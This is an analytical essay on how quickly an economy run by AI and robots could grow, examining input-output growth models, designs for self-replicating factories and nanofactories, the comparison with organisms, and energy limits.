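Each year, 10 percent of all machines wear out. If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $40 of steel for them, plus the steel that the steel industry itself uses. Steel output s must satisfy

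s = 40 + 0.2·s

so s = 50. The machine industry then needs $50 of installed machines and the steel industry $75, for a total of $125. Of the $100 of new machines, $12.50 replaces worn-out ones. The other $87.50 adds to the stock at a rate of

g = 87.50 / 125 = 0.70 per year

This is almost exactly one doubling a year. The machine industry alone has only $50 of equipment and seems able to replace itself in six months. Including the steel industry's equipment raises that to 15 months, without counting wear. Hanson's estimate of a doubling time of weeks to months may also leave out the equipment of supplying industries.

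For hundreds of industries the same balance is

x = M·x + W·x + g·K·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. M holds the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, K the equipment and buildings it needs, and W the yearly replacement of those that wear out. Household consumption and exports are zero. In the example, the need for steel fixes the ratio between the industries. With many kinds of capital goods, the best ratio depends on the growth rate, and the growth rate depends on the ratio, so one has to solve for both together. Rearranging gives

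(I − M − W)⁻¹·K·x = (1/g)·x

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem, which asks for a list x that the matrix on the left only multiplies by a number. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees one solution in which every industry's output is positive. The g in that solution is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced rate at which the economy can grow with given techniques if it reinvests all its output.

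Binder takes M from the American tables for 2017, which have 398 industries. He builds K from government estimates of the equipment and structures that industries own, plus roads, water systems and public power plants, for a total of about $34 trillion. These capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so he assigns each detailed industry the value of its group. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent.

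### From free labour to ordinary saving

The table shows Binder's continuous growth rates as he adds one cost after another. The columns differ in how long factories run. "Emergency" means round-the-clock staffing as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. "Continuous" means every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| Costs included | Current use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency | Continuous |
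|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Without consumption, it would grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or about 80 to 160 percent. With consumption, the rate would be 0.32 to 0.57, or about 38 to 77 percent. Growth of 100 percent a year, a continuous rate of 0.69, is within the first range but above the second.

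Even the free-labour rates are much higher than the 31 percent a year that the earlier formula gave for an automated economy reinvesting 80 percent of its output. Binder's economy reinvests everything, builds no houses or shops, and shifts production towards whatever it needs to copy itself.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 percent | 19.5 percent |
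| Machinery | 1.1 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Metal production | 0.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Electronics | 1.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Robots | none | 1.4 percent |
| Data centres | none | 0.5 percent |

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries at their current hours of operation, using coarser tables. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France one of the highest, at 0.68. The same method gives 0.54 for the United States. Binder leaves Ireland out of the average because multinational companies' profit-shifting inflates its measured output, and the United Kingdom because its capital data look faulty. The result does not depend on a peculiarity of the American accounts, but the rates, equivalent to growth of 48 to 97 percent a year, vary widely for economies with similar technology.

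Replacing workers costs little in the central case. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 at mass-production volumes and works almost without a break. If its work is valued at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. For computing needs, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000, or about 17 days of those workers' pay.

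By Binder's figures, if both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth with emergency staffing falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 10.5 to 18 months. This is a large effect, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Carlsmith's plausible range for computing spans four orders of magnitude, so a cost ten times higher is well within it. Binder acknowledges that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth severely, and he expects computing to keep getting cheaper.

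As ores get poorer, each tonne of metal requires more digging and equipment. Binder estimates that in an economy five times larger, copper mines would need twice as much capital per tonne and iron mines about 1.2 times as much. But metals are a small part of the cost of building things, so allowing for this effect across all metals lowers growth by only about 0.02.

Fuel is a bigger problem. People have already used about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy five times as large would take more oil than remains. Binder's summary accounts for this by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need, which gives 0.70. But his separate estimates for a fully electric economy are much lower, at 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at projected 2030 costs. The same construction delays would reduce these to about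 0.40 to 0.44, or roughly 50 to 55 percent a year. Binder accepts that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than to one at today's production costs. An economy using present methods and emergency staffing would therefore grow by well under 100 percent a year if it stopped burning coal and gas, even if it consumed nothing.

Delays reduce growth because a half-built factory ties up materials while producing nothing. With a delay of τ years and a growth rate of g, a machine that enters service today was built from the smaller output of τ years ago, so capital needs are in effect e^(g·τ) times as large. In the two-industry example, a six-month delay lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.52 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 12 to 16 months.

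Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Companies pay for a building gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. An average delay of two years for structures would reduce growth with emergency staffing from 0.79 to about 0.48, before allowing for fuel and mining.

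The growth rate is also sensitive to how much output people consume. Binder uses a standard model of saving, associated with the economist Frank Ramsey, in which

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so if ρ is small, people reinvest between half and all of net output. Binder's illustration implies a little over half. People now reinvest far less. By his account, they consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

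He argues that competition would push saving up. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large as the second after two years. Such high returns on investment would also give people a strong reason to save. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither comes from the tables, and the share of output reinvested affects growth as much as any of the engineering assumptions.

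### How long today's economy would take to change

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks how quickly the present American economy could get there after full automation. A simple version has an automated sector that reinvests its own output and also receives a fraction i of the existing economy's output each year. If the existing economy produces Y and the automated sector owns capital C, then

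dC/dt = g·C + i·Y

Let v be the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. The automated sector matches the existing economy after

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/i)

The investment share i appears only inside a logarithm, so starting with a small share adds relatively little time. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if the existing economy contributes 13 percent of its output, and in about twelve years if it contributes 0.1 percent.

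The fuller model has 71 industries, each with limited equipment. An imaginary planner decides what to build while keeping every kind of consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they are now very small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives the years until utility output reaches each level if new capital comes into use immediately.

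| Output of utilities | Current hours of operation | Emergency staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times present | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With emergency staffing, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most of the existing $50 trillion of buildings and equipment is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

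The planner's economy reinvests over 60 percent of its output by the second year and almost 90 percent by the fourth. The next table shows results with limited saving and added delays, still with emergency staffing. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the time the second doubling takes.

| Limit on saving (share of GDP) | Construction delay | First doubling | Second doubling | Yearly growth during second doubling |
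|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 64 percent |
| No effective limit | 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 35 percent |
| 30 percent | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years | 28 percent |
| 30 percent | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 24 percent |

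None of these cases reaches growth of 100 percent a year in its first two doublings, though the economy would still be speeding up at that point. With saving of 30 percent, which Binder takes as roughly today's rate, and a six-month delay, growth would not reach the threshold for explosive growth, but it would still be about eight times the present growth rate of world output.

The starting point could differ from Binder's in either direction. Investors might take time to redirect their money, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But full automation would also take time to arrive, so the economy might already have moved towards machinery and robots by then. Current spending on data centres is a shift of this kind, though only a small part of it goes on equipment for making other equipment.

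### Older and cheaper ways of making things

Present factories suit an economy in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap. Full automation would reverse this. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth would be if industry adapted, using only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

Binder is most confident about cutting spending on things that only human workers need. Offices account for the largest savings, but driver's cabs, locker rooms, payroll departments and staff lunches would also be unnecessary. Some of his figures are guesses, such as a uniform 10 percent cut for machines and buildings that people now operate or occupy.

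Better management would help less. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 percent more than the average factory from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing strategy and errors in the data. Closing that much would raise productivity by around 12 percent in a typical manufacturing industry. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a tenfold gain from AI-directed labour includes a tripling of output from better-run firms, and that tripling looks far too high by comparison.

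Shorter-lived equipment could speed growth further. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life, so it would be better to build a cheaper one that wore out sooner. Binder's cautious case reduces capital needs by 10 percent. His more ambitious case depends on limits for each type of equipment that he got from the AI model Claude and that are not based on measurements.

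Finally, industry could use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost only about 8 percent of present wages for the same work. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, but Binder has to extend those results to a fall of more than 90 percent. He warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously.

An alternative to that extrapolation is to use historical American input-output tables, which go back to 1947. The von Neumann growth rate they imply has more than halved since then. Manufacturers have mostly progressed by replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per dollar of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment may therefore be a better model for a robot economy than a modern mill with five workers and far more equipment.

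Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. All use robots and computers from the 2017 island, but each otherwise uses the methods of its own year. They can trade 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. A computer program picks the cheapest source of each good. The rates below assume emergency staffing and no consumption.

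| Methods | Continuous rate | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 97 percent |
| Without the costs of human presence | 0.88 | 141 percent |
| With all four changes described above | 1.28 to 1.41 | 260 to 310 percent |
| Without human presence, plus historical methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 206 percent |
| Historical methods for all 97 goods, with cheaper capital and better management | 1.69 to 1.84 | 440 to 530 percent |

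His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. With the same saving as in Part 1, the rate would be roughly 0.55 to 1.2, or annual growth of about 73 to 230 percent. Growth of 100 percent a year would then be possible even with substantial consumption.

These higher rates assume much shorter delays, because Binder removes all time spent on regulation and uses the fastest construction on record. The faster an economy grows, the more delays limit its growth. For an economy that could grow at 2 a year without delays, a six-month delay cuts the rate to 1.13. Doubling the productivity of its capital then raises the rate only to 1.71. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of poorer ores and scarcer fuel for the new methods.

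The historical comparison is suggestive, but it may be too favourable to old factories. Binder uses a 2017 survey to estimate how much round-the-clock operation would raise output, then applies the same factor to every year. If factories in 1947 already used their equipment more fully than those in 2017, this counts some of the gain twice. Old plants may also have needed less capital because they did less to control pollution, and pollution would still matter to people living nearby.

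### What the tables leave out

Input-output tables record dollars, but an economy needs physical goods to copy itself. The prices themselves are a smaller problem than they seem. In the two-industry example, doubling the price of steel doubles the dollars of steel in each machine but halves the machines needed per dollar of steel, so growth stays at 0.70. Measuring in dollars becomes a problem when one industry includes very different products. In the tables, a dollar of pumps and a dollar of the most advanced chip-making equipment count as nearly interchangeable if they fall in the same category, although nobody can turn a pump factory into a maker of chip-making equipment.

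Several readers raised this point about chips in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One had expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck but said he had not investigated the question in detail. His answer is convincing for an economy that already has a large chip industry, but less so for the first few years, when a handful of specialised suppliers would all have to expand at once.

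The capital figures may also understate the capital needed for copying, because they are net of depreciation. A ten-year-old press may have lost much of its value yet work as well as a new one. If the average machine had lost a third of its value but none of its output, a newly built economy would need 50% more capital per dollar of output. Fewer machines would need replacing in the early years, which would offset part of the difference.

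Binder assumes that every robot has the abilities of the worker it replaces. He argues that control, rather than hardware, has always limited robots. Industrial arms have surpassed human strength and precision for half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. An AI that can do any remote job should be able to operate such machines. But his examples of current robot work are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. He accepts that present humanoids may lack dexterity, so he is still assuming that $30,000 robots could maintain a blast furnace.

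People could do any tasks that could not be automated. Binder calculates that if humans had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold expansion. As the earlier example of weak links shows, this depends on workers moving to the remaining tasks. That would work for tasks most people could learn quickly, but not for tasks that require scarce skills or are not limited by the number of workers, such as legal approval. Binder also points out that fast growth in physical production requires automating only industries such as mining, manufacturing and construction, not services such as babysitting and singing.

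The equation does not include land or permits. Waiting for a permit slows growth less than building does, because few materials are tied up and companies can apply years ahead. A firm limit on sites, power lines or pollution would be more serious, since no amount of saving could overcome it. Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy without stopping it. He argues that some state or country would allow the robots because the profits would be so large, and that others would follow to avoid falling behind. This is a forecast about politics, and even if it is right, one permissive country's economy would have to become very large before its growth could double world output every year.

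Another reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder measures physical output, so falling prices do not reduce his growth rates, but someone must still want the goods enough to keep reinvesting. He answers that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, production would meet that demand in three or four years. Further growth would need new kinds of demand, such as the arms races and vast ideological projects that other commenters suggested.

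Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted it objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. This fairly describes the tables, which put a limit on growth under stated conditions. In Part 1, however, Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests otherwise, since the economists' median forecast was only 3.5 percent a year even in its rapid scenario. That scenario stops short of full automation, but the economists also expected slow adoption, and Binder's equation does not include how quickly companies would adopt robots or governments would let them build.

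## Designs for self-replicating machines and nanofactories, and the comparison with living things

Input-output tables describe a whole economy of hundreds of industries copying itself. Engineers have also sketched much smaller self-replicating systems, in which a set of machines can together build a full copy of itself from raw materials. The designs range from a 443-tonne space probe that would take 54 years to copy itself to a desktop factory that would take an hour.

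A replication time means little unless one knows what the machines start with. The mathematician John von Neumann, who studied the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s, noted that self-replication is trivial if the parts are complex enough. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Engineers say a system has closure if it can make all its own parts, supply its own energy and control its own work.

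### A factory on the Moon

Freitas and Gilbreath's book describes a ten-week NASA study from the summer of 1980. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, with lunar soil and sunlight as its only inputs. Robots would dig the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, furnaces and lasers would shape the parts, and other robots would assemble them. A roof of solar panels would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

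The team assumed, rather than calculated, a replication time of one year. It then estimated that producing 100 tonnes of parts in a year would take between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery. The assumptions of 100 tonnes and one year are therefore roughly consistent, but the range is wide. The chemical plant alone could weigh from 15 to 76 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

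NASA's self-copying factory would double every working year, which the study's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night. The factory would therefore grow by 41 percent per calendar year rather than 100 percent. If all the finished machines helped to build the next one, growth would reach 65 percent.

Researchers who had earlier studied manufacturing in space expected to make 90 to 96 percent of the necessary mass on site and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for complete closure, with nothing imported, and calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. A design limited to 18 chemical elements needs 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery. One that uses the 84 elements in American industry's materials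 needs almost 3,000 kg. In both cases, the first 90 percent of the material requires at most 14 kg of soil, so importing the last few percent could be much cheaper than making it on site.

A small colony can reasonably rely on imports, but a system that gets even 4 percent of its mass from slower-growing suppliers can keep doubling only until it needs everything they make.

Chips are the weakest part of the claim to closure. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the study's summary table allows 3 tonnes for making electronics, while an appendix puts the chip plant at 7 tonnes. One machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire 100-tonne seed. A lunar factory could make simpler chips, but it would then need more of them to control its robots.

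### Machines made from desert soil

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed filling deserts with solar panels and small robots that would build more panels and robots. The robots would weigh about 20 kg and run on electrified ceramic tracks, with roughly one robot for every 10 square metres. Freitas and Merkle report that their number would double every three to six months, or grow by 300 to 1,500 percent a year.

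The inputs would be sunlight, air and ordinary soil. Furnaces at up to 2,300°C would use silicon and carbon to strip oxygen from the metals in the soil. Lackner and Wendt wanted to rely on the ten most common elements so that the colony would not have to process huge amounts of soil to get rare ones. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that companies had already extracted several metals by similar methods, including aluminium in a pilot plant, but found the heat too expensive.

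The plan includes no imported parts, but Lackner and Wendt did not show that the colony could operate without them. They listed the elements in soil but not the elements that the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant would need. They also did not design any actual robot, since they only wanted to show that the idea was not impossible. They estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

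The doubling time is also a loose estimate. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. That is twenty doublings, which would bring the colony to only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America in ten years would take a doubling every three to four months.

### Desktop nanofactories

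Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler described a desktop system of this kind in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to Freitas and Merkle, it would turn a solution of small organic molecules into about 1 kg of product an hour. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would join the molecules into ever larger components, ending with a product about 20 cm across.

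Phoenix (2003) notes in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that Drexler estimated the system's mass, volume and replication time (one hour) but did not specify the assembly operations, the robots or their controls. Drexler also relied on molecular mills, in which each station along a moving belt repeats a single chemical operation. Mills would be fast, but nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all its own parts.

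Chris Phoenix's design instead uses programmable fabricators, each about 200 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Every three hours, each fabricator would build a block about its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. In each of 19 rounds, other machinery would join sets of eight blocks into blocks twice as wide, ending with a 10.5-cm cube. Many fabricators have to work at once, because a single one placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram.

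The factory would weigh 9.4 kg and make 4 kg of product per cycle. Phoenix estimates that the factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. It would need chemical feedstock, coolant and about 200 kilowatts of power from outside.

The main gap is the fabricator, which Phoenix assumed but did not design. He based it loosely on a mechanism proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, which would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Phoenix got the three-hour cycle by assuming that such a mechanism could run ten times as fast, and he calls the result "plausible, though not defensible". At Merkle's speed, the factory would take five to seven days to copy itself. The blogger selenite0 thinks the basic design could work, but expects it to need a lot of supporting infrastructure and to copy itself more slowly than Phoenix claims.

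Robert Freitas, who had edited the NASA report, worked with Merkle on building such a machine. Their Nanofactory Collaboration aimed to design, and ultimately build, a nanofactory made of the same kind of diamond-like parts it could make. They also proposed their own assembler, which they said would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match organisms of the same mass.

### Why small machines copy themselves faster

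In a 2003 debate that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, which raises a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor. Suppose a robot arm adds parts that each weigh 1 percent as much as the arm, so that 100 movements produce its own mass. An arm 10 cm long that moves 10 cm a second needs one second per movement, so it produces its own mass in 100 seconds. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, does so in a ten-thousandth of a second.

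The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology calculates a much larger gain, about 10,000-fold for every tenfold reduction in size. It assumes that each operation adds the same amount of material whatever the tool's size, while the tool's mass falls a thousandfold. This model better suits a machine that places one atom at a time. If Phoenix's fabricator were twice as wide, it would contain eight times as many atoms and place them half as fast, so its cycle would last 48 hours instead of three.

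Copying a small factory takes about as much energy per kilogram as copying a large one. NASA's figures for its lunar factory imply about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new machinery, and Phoenix assumes 140 for his nanofactory. The nanofactory copies itself faster because it uses more power, about 21,000 watts per kilogram of its own mass compared with 17 for the lunar factory. NASA also counted the solar panels as part of the factory, whereas Phoenix left out the power supply, which would take about 2,000 square metres of the desert solar collectors he describes.

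Freitas and Merkle compared replication time with mass for 126 species and nine machines, real or proposed. The trend line through their data is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ · M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. Something 10,000 times heavier therefore takes ten times as long to reproduce. The table applies the formula to the designs.

| System | Mass | Time on the trend line | Time proposed by designers |
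|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix's fabricator | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 22 minutes | 3 hours |
| Phoenix's whole nanofactory | 9.4 kg | 1 year | 9 to 12 hours |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert robot | 20 kg | 1.2 years | 3 to 6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 working year |
| Freitas's 1980 space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle say the large machines lie close to the line. That is true on a chart spanning 20 orders of magnitude, but NASA's figure differs from the line by a factor of ten. The proposed times are assumptions and estimates, so they cannot confirm that machines follow the same rule as organisms. A nanofactory would replicate faster than the trend predicts for its total mass because trillions of small units would grow at once, as in a colony of bacteria.

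Freitas and Merkle conclude that only microscopic replicators make commercial sense. A large one could take 2 to 20 years to complete the 20 doublings needed to grow a millionfold, and by then its design might be obsolete. Obsolescence is a real problem, but they also appeal to ordinary investment returns, which is unconvincing. Something that grows a millionfold in 20 years doubles every year, which is an extraordinary return even after large operating costs.

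### Whether anyone can build a nanofactory

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around it, and a space one nanometre wide has no room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so an atom might stick to them instead of going where it should.

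Drexler answered that his design did not use fingers of this kind. A tool would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right place on the workpiece, where it would react through its own chemistry. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that join amino acids into proteins, show that molecular machines can build complex things to a stored plan. Smalley replied in 2003 that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so they cannot make steel, silicon or diamond. Without ribosomes or enzymes, he thought, simple mechanical motion could not reliably guide molecules through a reaction. Drexler responded that a nanofactory would work in dry conditions, with different chemistry.

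Experiments have since weakened Smalley's argument against moving single atoms mechanically. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. Such experiments do not resolve his broader question of whether a machine could carry out a long series of different reactions quickly and with very few errors.

In 2006 the US National Research Council sided with neither man in its review, *A Matter of Size*. It accepted that theoretical calculations about such systems were possible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates, efficiency or range of chemical reactions. It recommended experiments to connect the theory with practice. Open Philanthropy later found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. GiveWell's *Risks from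 atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reports that the technology received little explicit attention in universities, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

Laboratories can now do several of the necessary things separately:

- **Placing atoms.** In 2008 the Osaka researchers wrote the letters "Si" by swapping 12 atoms into place on a surface at room temperature, which took about an hour and a half. Phoenix's fabricator would have to place about 130,000 atoms a second, almost 60 million times as fast, and build three-dimensional moving parts with them. Other groups have put single phosphorus atoms into silicon to make transistors.
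- **Building molecules to a plan.** In 2013 chemists in Manchester made an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours for each one, while a ribosome adds up to 20 a second.
- **Copying.** In 2017 researchers in New York made small rafts of folded DNA that acted as templates for more rafts, roughly doubling with every cycle of heat and ultraviolet light. The researchers supplied the DNA tiles ready-made, so this is closer to von Neumann's trivial case than to manufacture from raw materials.

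None of these devices makes its own parts. The microscope that moves atoms is the product of a long industrial supply chain, and nothing it builds could replace one of its components. To copy itself, a system would have to combine precise placement, high speed and a wide range of parts, and build its own motors, controls and repair equipment.

Drexler expects intermediate steps. In Open Philanthropy's (2015) summary, his proposed path begins with molecular "3D printers" that assemble themselves in solution and join biological or similar building blocks. These would build more capable devices, leading eventually to dry nanofactories that make hard materials. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which goes through Drexler's book chapter by chapter, includes a plan for experiments. The path is reasonable, but it provides no basis for estimating when the last step would happen.

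### What cheap manufacturing would change

Even a working nanofactory might do little for total growth. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, puts manufacturing at about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, and physical capital at about a third of that. If factory equipment became free, goods would cost about 5 percent less, and the same spending would buy about 5 percent more. If all manufacturing became free, it would buy about 18 percent more. An economy growing 3 percent a year makes the first gain in less than two years and the second in less than six.

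A calculation for the whole economy gives a similar result. Hanson (2000), *Re: Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary*, puts manufacturing at 17 percent of the American economy and the earnings of physical capital at about 20 percent of income, so the physical capital used in manufacturing earns only about 3.5 percent of income.

Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, adds one assumption at a time to show which costs would disappear.

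| Added assumption | Economic effect |
|---|---|
| Factories can place some atoms exactly | New products, such as smaller computers and medical implants |
| General-purpose plants replace specialised ones | Cheaper design and retooling, more variety |
| Small automated plants near homes do most manufacturing | Transport and factory labour cost very little |
| Plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | Equipment costs very little, but energy, materials, waste disposal, design, marketing and regulation remain |
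| A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | Possibly a sudden, large cost advantage for whoever does it first |

The second step is already difficult. A specialised machine is usually faster and wastes less than a general one. General-purpose computers won because mass production made them cheap and programming them was easier than designing a new device for each task. It is unclear whether general factories would have the same advantages. Hanson points out that nanofactories that can copy themselves will change little if ordinary ones are already common.

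Cost shares are a good guide to the effects of small changes, but they could badly understate the effect of a large one. Nanofactories that made solar panels, mining equipment and building materials would also reduce the costs of energy, inputs and construction. The gains would then reach much more of the economy than the few percent of income that factory equipment earns now.

The economy's growth rate would still depend on whatever remained slow. If an automated economy doubled every year and nanofactories eliminated 90 percent of the capital it needed per dollar of output, it would grow ten times as fast, doubling about every five weeks. Even nanofactories that copied themselves in an hour couldn't shorten this doubling time, because the economy would still have to reproduce the other 10 percent of its capital by the old methods.

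Labour is the other large cost. Hanson's argument about automated factories, which IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes in connection with nanotechnology, depends on machines replacing human work, whether or not the machines are nanoscale. People would also have to keep reinvesting. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) describes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits returns, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. Nanotechnology could push the economy into the fast mode by making investment much more productive, but only if it could produce most kinds of capital and the economy needed few human workers.

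### The comparison with living things

Organisms are the only complete self-replicating systems that build themselves from simple materials without human help. Some bacteria and algae double in a few hours or less. Forethought's note uses such examples to estimate how fast its final stage, nanotechnology, could become. Davidson and Hadshar focus on animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings, because they think bacteria may be too simple to go on to build complex machines. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A population that doubles every six weeks grows about 400-fold in a year.

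Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. Freitas and Merkle draw nearly the opposite lesson, treating biological replication times as the minimum performance to expect from future machines. Neither conclusion follows directly from the biological examples. An organism shows that its own combination of materials, energy and abilities can reproduce at a certain speed, but doesn't set a limit in either direction for a machine made of different materials.

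As a check, Davidson and Hadshar extend industrial learning curves until the number of humanoid robots has grown a billionfold. Starting from a doubling time of one year, their slow, middle and fast cases end with doubling times of a few days, a few hours and less than a second. The last result is physically absurd, which suggests that such curves cannot continue over so large an increase. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the factories and infrastructure that robots would need.

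The rat example has a similar gap: it counts only the rats, which is like counting a factory's own equipment and leaving out its suppliers. Rats eat grain, meat and other food that living things have already made, so a growing colony needs a food supply that grows just as fast, and a field of wheat takes months to mature.

Algae are a better comparison because they need only sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. They show that a solar-powered system can double within a day from simple inputs. But algae get their minerals already dissolved in water, while an industrial system would have to dig and refine most of its metals. Maximum growth also never lasts long. Starting from one bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram, a population that doubled every hour would outweigh the Earth in less than six days.

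An economy also needs things that fast-growing organisms do not make, such as steel beams, electric motors, furnaces and computer chips. Living things can produce strong structures, but slowly, since a tree takes decades to grow a thick trunk. No organism can switch from reproducing to making arbitrary products, although genetic engineers have given microbes a limited version of this ability. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial replicators could stop multiplying at some point and start making more complex machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI.

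Industry already grows engineered yeast and bacteria in large tanks to make insulin, enzymes and other chemicals. Yeast can double in about two hours, but the pharmaceutical industry and the wider economy grow far more slowly, because companies still have to supply sugar, build tanks, purify the product and find buyers, and those activities grow at ordinary industrial speeds.

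## Energy, materials and waste heat: how fast physical growth could be and how long it could last

The energy and time needed to build new equipment limit how fast an economy can double, while the supply of sunlight and metals, and the heat the Earth can shed, limit how many times it can double. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that people who cite physical limits against explosive growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. More recent estimates suggest that energy supply could in principle double within weeks, but that an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the Earth's limits in about a decade.

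### Energy payback as a speed limit

An energy system's payback time, T, is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. Suppose that all the output of a power system with capacity P goes into building more of the same system. Then

dP/dt = P / T

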